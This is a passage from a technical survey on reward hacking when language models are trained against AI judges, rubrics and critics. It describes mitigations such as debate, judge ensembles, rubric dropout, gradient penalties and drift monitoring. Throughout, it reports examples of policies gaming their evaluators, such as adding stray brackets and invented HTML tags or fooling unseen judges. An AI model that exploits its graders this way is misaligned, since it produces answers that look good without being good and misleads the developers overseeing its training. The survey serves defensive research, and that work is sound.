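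Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the task's difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and recognise most of the mistakes, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all of the policy's parameters.

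This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two experiments differed in so many ways. Speaking last cannot by itself explain the difference, since the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main set-up. Their critic dominated the debate when they removed the word limit, so both studies show that a critic will exploit a judge if the rules allow it.

Accuracy may have risen in Wells and colleagues' runs because their algorithm, like GRPO, cancels any penalty that a harsh critic applies equally to every solution. The solver can keep learning as long as its better solutions pass the critic slightly more often than its worse ones.

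### Which critics help

A critic can add information only if it knows something the judge does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points and reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and adding it made the judge less likely to check the answer. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before training, developers can measure whether the critic is better than the judge at identifying right answers and whether the judge still checks them.

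It is less clear whether the critic needs training. To approximate training with less compute, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n selection, sampling 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critique prevented this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. An extra reply from the solver helped on programming problems and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

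Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a fixed critic worked no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. Selection from a few dozen samples may be too weak to show why. During longer training, a policy can learn habits that get past a fixed critic on many problems, and selecting answers to one problem at a time cannot reveal those habits.

In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic proposed test cases that a program might fail. With a fixed critic, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy adapted. When the critic kept learning, the share stayed above 39%.

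### Beyond checkable mathematics

Competition mathematics suits debate unusually well because a critic can point to a particular line and the judge can check it. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one when correctness is ambiguous or depends on values. Their accuracy measure also does not account for flawed reasoning that leads to a correct final answer.

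The researchers benefited from an answer key, which developers of open-ended tasks would not have. Those developers could see from the rewards alone that a critic was winning every debate. But without a trusted measure of quality, they could not tell whether a 100-word limit was blocking empty rhetoric or valid objections.

The evidence from other subjects is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known science and technology. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their initial accuracy was low because the researchers had induced a false belief about the topic in about half of them. Conversing with a single advocate did not improve accuracy. Among AI judges tested without induced false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85%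 to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The study used claims that had right answers, and no model was trained on the verdicts.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to debate questions about passages of several thousand words. One model broke a claim into smaller claims, and another estimated the probability that each was true. The models learned to exploit weak estimates or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the strategies that debate theory assumes and those that models learn in training. However, their models had only 1 billion parameters and may have been too small to argue usefully about passages that long.

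Wu and colleagues partly address this problem by settling each objection with something other than the judge's impression. In their experiments on short biographies, the critic picked out one claim that was likely to be false, and an outside checker compared it with Wikipedia. The critic was rewarded only if the checker confirmed the error. For Qwen3-8B, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every claim during training led to 86.7% and took more than five times as many checks. But when the researchers replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones in a test on a smaller model, accuracy fell below its starting level. The method therefore extends to open-ended writing only where something can confirm the objection, which is possible for a date of birth but not for a complaint that an essay is dull.

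For tasks with no such check, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a more powerful model, kept out of training, to measure quality. But Liu and colleagues' policies fooled judges they had never trained against, so researchers would still need to read the answers themselves.

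## Combining, limiting and updating evaluators

An answer that fools one evaluator may not fool another, so developers sometimes train against several at once. They can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with the variance of the scores as the penalty.

| Answer | Judges' scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
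|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fools one judge | 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Fools all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging the scores still ranks the answer that one judge overrates above the sound answer, while the two more cautious rules do not. All three rules fail when the judges make the same mistake.

### Why more judges stop helping

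Suppose the errors of k judges have the same variance, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the judges' scores then leaves this share of the variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

When the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.6, averaging three judges leaves 73% of a single judge's error variance, averaging ten leaves 64%, and no number of judges gets it below 60%. Three such judges are equivalent to 1.4 judges with independent errors, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.7.

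Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this formula to picking the highest-scoring of K answers. If the errors have no heavy tails, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the averaged error. v excludes any error common to all answers to the prompt, since that error cannot affect the choice. With ρ = 0.6, using three judges instead of one lowers the limit by 14%, but searching about 530 answers instead of 100 cancels that improvement.

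Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the judges' scores alone. If every judge adds 0.2 to answers with a confident tone, the scores are the same as they would be if a confident tone made answers 0.2 better. Agreement between the judges doesn't rule out a shared error, because disagreement reflects only the errors that averaging already reduces.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models often reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model fine-tuning than when they differed only in the fine-tuning. According to Afrin and Shihab, the same study showed that policies could still exploit errors shared by every member.

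Afrin and Shihab's own test compared the scoring rules on 120 school mathematics problems. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five evaluators scored them. Choosing answers by their average score gave a right answer for 10.0% of the problems. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores, or with the disagreement penalty, gave one for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Using all five evaluators instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The model solved only 3% of the problems, so the test is weak evidence about stronger policies.

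### Panels of different models

Choosing judges from different companies makes their errors less alike, but not independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was taken to be the majority verdict of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

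The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels across the datasets Kohli tested. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of them. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers to the same prompt, the panel was again worth about two judges.

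*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on similar tasks. The choice of judges mattered more than their number. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate but less similar ones raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure, with ten open-weight judges equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the judges' shared errors. The paper also shows that counting every vote as separate evidence exaggerates certainty. In repeated samples of 100 answer pairs, this produced a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

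### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues designed *rubric dropout* to stop training from rewarding the same shortcut at every step. It removes a random part of the rubric each time but always keeps at least three criteria. The grader applies the same remaining criteria to every answer in a GRPO group, so the grades stay comparable. An opening summary that satisfies only "well-organized" earns nothing when that criterion is missing, but an answer that does better on most criteria usually keeps its advantage.

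The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, after the scores had started to fall in the run without dropout.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
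| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Yang and colleagues tried dropping about 60% of the criteria in only one setting. This did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered what makes an answer good.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score in science fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. In medicine, the peaks were almost equal, at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with it, so a developer who knew when to stop training would have gained little from dropout.

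Most of these results also come from single runs. In medicine, Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter policy twice with half the criteria dropped, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. The second score is no better than the score without dropout, so chance could explain much of the benefit there. The gains in science are larger and more convincing.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, which raises the chance to 50%. It improved gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain depends on the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs, and shrinks to less than 1 point when both runs of each method are included.

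### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the evaluator alone and change how the policy learns from it. A few stray brackets may greatly raise a judge's score for an answer without making the answer any better. True quality seldom changes so abruptly, so a place where the reward jumps after a small change is likely to be an error. The researchers therefore train the policy to maximise

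average proxy reward − γ × (size of its gradient)²

The gradient measures how quickly the average reward changes as the policy's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then favours flat regions over sharp peaks. Unlike a KL penalty, the gradient penalty does not tie the policy to its starting model. It also adds little to training time. In one set-up, each policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

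The table shows accuracy on school mathematics after training with a small judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B, that could see the correct answer.

| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Answers checked by a program, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without a penalty, the policy exploited the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The gradient penalty prevented most of the damage, but a simple program was still a better grader. Each figure for the larger policy comes from a single run.

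On general requests, a 3-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time when trained with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the training preferences and also judged the final comparisons, so the test would miss any of its errors that the policies had learned.

The same idea may partly explain why it helps to replace the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reference while training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, the gradient shrank before each replacement and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. The final policy's win rate was 78.1%, compared with 62.2% with a fixed reference. One of the four models they tested did not benefit.

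Evaluators can also be wrong in flat regions. For example, a judge that gives long answers slightly higher scores may have no sharp peak for the penalty to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could encourage reward hacking in such cases, though they did not see this in their experiments.

### Repairing a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding loopholes in a rubric before the policy does. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. In one example, the original rubric checked only that the answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed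 Paris in Asia got full marks.

Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best alternative method. The figure fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria.

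Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures, though sometimes by a small margin. Qwen3-4B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the next best method. The evidence that repairing rubrics reduces reward hacking is indirect, because the study did not track gold and proxy scores through training. Mistakes by the judge that confirms the defects can also enter the rubric.

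### Updating the evaluator during training

A repaired rubric covers only the loopholes that the attacking model found, and the policy may find others. Developers can respond by collecting new human judgments. Christiano and colleagues (2017) updated their reward model with new human comparisons of the current policy's behavior, an approach that Ackermann and colleagues describe as effective in principle but costly. Many newer systems use models to make the updates.

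*Cooper* (2025) trained a reward model alongside a policy for mathematics. With a fixed reward model, accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped almost to its maximum. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%. Updating therefore prevented the collapse, but final accuracy was no higher than the fixed-model run's accuracy before it fell.

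A rubric can become less useful even if the policy never exploits it, because a criterion that every answer in a group meets no longer affects training. *RARE* (2026), which trained models to write video scripts, found that this happened to more and more of its original criteria as training went on. To measure the effect of revising the rubric, the researchers trained two copies of the same checkpoint for 20 steps, one with the old rubric and one with the new. The new rubric led to better scripts at all three checkpoints they tested.

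The order of the revisions also matters. *MetaRubric* (2026) changed 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria during training. Restarting training with the final rubric in place from the first step recovered only 5.0% of the original gain in one test and 20.7% in another. The criteria seem to help most when they target the mistakes the policy is currently making.

Revisions can also catch habits nobody predicted. *DR Tulu* (2025) writes new criteria by comparing the policy's current answers with one another. When a policy trained to write research reports began to answer in Python code, the system added a criterion against it, and the habit became less common.

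#### Keeping the standard in place

An evaluator that learns from the policy's answers may learn the same shortcuts as the policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites a system called URPO, in which purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator. The paper concludes that human preference data from outside the loop is still necessary.

Some systems keep part of the evaluation standard constant. *AMARIS* (2026) has anchor criteria that the updating model cannot change and other criteria that it can. It also instructs the updating model to make few or no changes while training is going well, because drastic changes can destabilise the policy.

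Other methods tie the evaluator to results. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two of them. ARCO requires the scores for individual steps to add up to the task's final outcome, and ECHO updates its critic only when following the critic's advice improves the policy. Both need a trustworthy measure of the outcome, which open-ended tasks lack.

The choice of model that makes the updates also matters. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains its evaluator jointly with the policy, while the earlier OnlineRubrics has an external model add criteria. Training will not adapt an external model to the policy's usual outputs, but the model will keep missing any kinds of errors it missed at the start.

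### When the inputs change

A fixed judge can start to agree less with people even when no policy is training against it. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this *judge drift*. They had judges rate 500 turns of online shopping conversations from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity. After turn 214, they abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations.

The effect on a judge with a fixed prompt depended on the change. For GPT-5.4 nano, the reported improvements over this judge imply that the judge's average error rose from roughly 0.5 to 0.75 points in one of three kinds of test. Its error fell in the other two because the new conversations happened to suit it better.

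Updating the prompt with human ratings usually reduced the error, but it could make the judge too specialised. In one case, the updated judge's error was 0.36 before the change and 1.10 just after it. The next scheduled update did not fix this, and the error reached 1.33, about twice that of the judge whose prompt was never updated. The updated judge's error had fallen to 0.44 by the end.

Updating the prompt in response to recent errors worked better than updating it on a schedule. In a different test, updating the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 ratings reached 0.4 lowered the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47. However, the system received accurate human ratings immediately, and real feedback is usually slower and less reliable.

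### A procedure for detecting drift

Developers can start by setting aside prompts with known correct answers or careful human labels, and keeping those labels away from both the policy and the training judge. At regular intervals, the policy answers the prompts, and the developers record its true accuracy and the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. The set has to be large enough to detect small declines. At an accuracy of about 30%, 200 prompts give a margin of error of 6 percentage points, which would hide a 3-point decline, while 1,000 prompts give a margin of about 3 points. Using the same prompts at every check also makes changes easier to see.

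Measuring a judge's accuracy is not enough to tell how useful it will be for training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had GPT-OSS-20B rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. Its verdicts became less accurate in all four settings measured, yet training with its scores produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the finer scale led to fewer ties.

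A judge from another model family can then grade a larger sample of open-ended answers, as Yang and colleagues did every 20 steps. If the training score keeps rising while the other judge's score falls, that is a warning sign. But a single outside judge may be misleading. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside evaluators from different families and found that the evaluators' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

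People should compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier checkpoint, without knowing which is which. They should see cases on which the judges agree as well as cases on which they disagree, because errors that the judges share will be among the cases of agreement. A hundred comparisons have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so they can reveal only large changes in overall preference, but reading the same answers can expose an obvious trick much sooner.

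If the evaluator changes during training, each new version should also grade a fixed set of old answers. Because the answers stay the same, a change in their scores means that the grading standard has changed.

Developers should choose a stopping rule before training begins. They might stop when the outside score has stayed below its best value for three consecutive checks while the training score kept rising, then return to the best saved checkpoint. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, where the gold score peaked around step 240, this rule could have ended training at step 300 instead of step 600. Requiring a 3-point drop would prevent many false alarms, but it might have delayed the stop until after step 400. Signals that take less compute, such as a sudden rise in gradient size or a change of direction in the self-internalization gap, could prompt an extra check between scheduled ones.

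Choosing the best of 30 checkpoints also favours one with a lucky score, so the developers need to measure the chosen policy on a second hidden set that they did not use to choose it.
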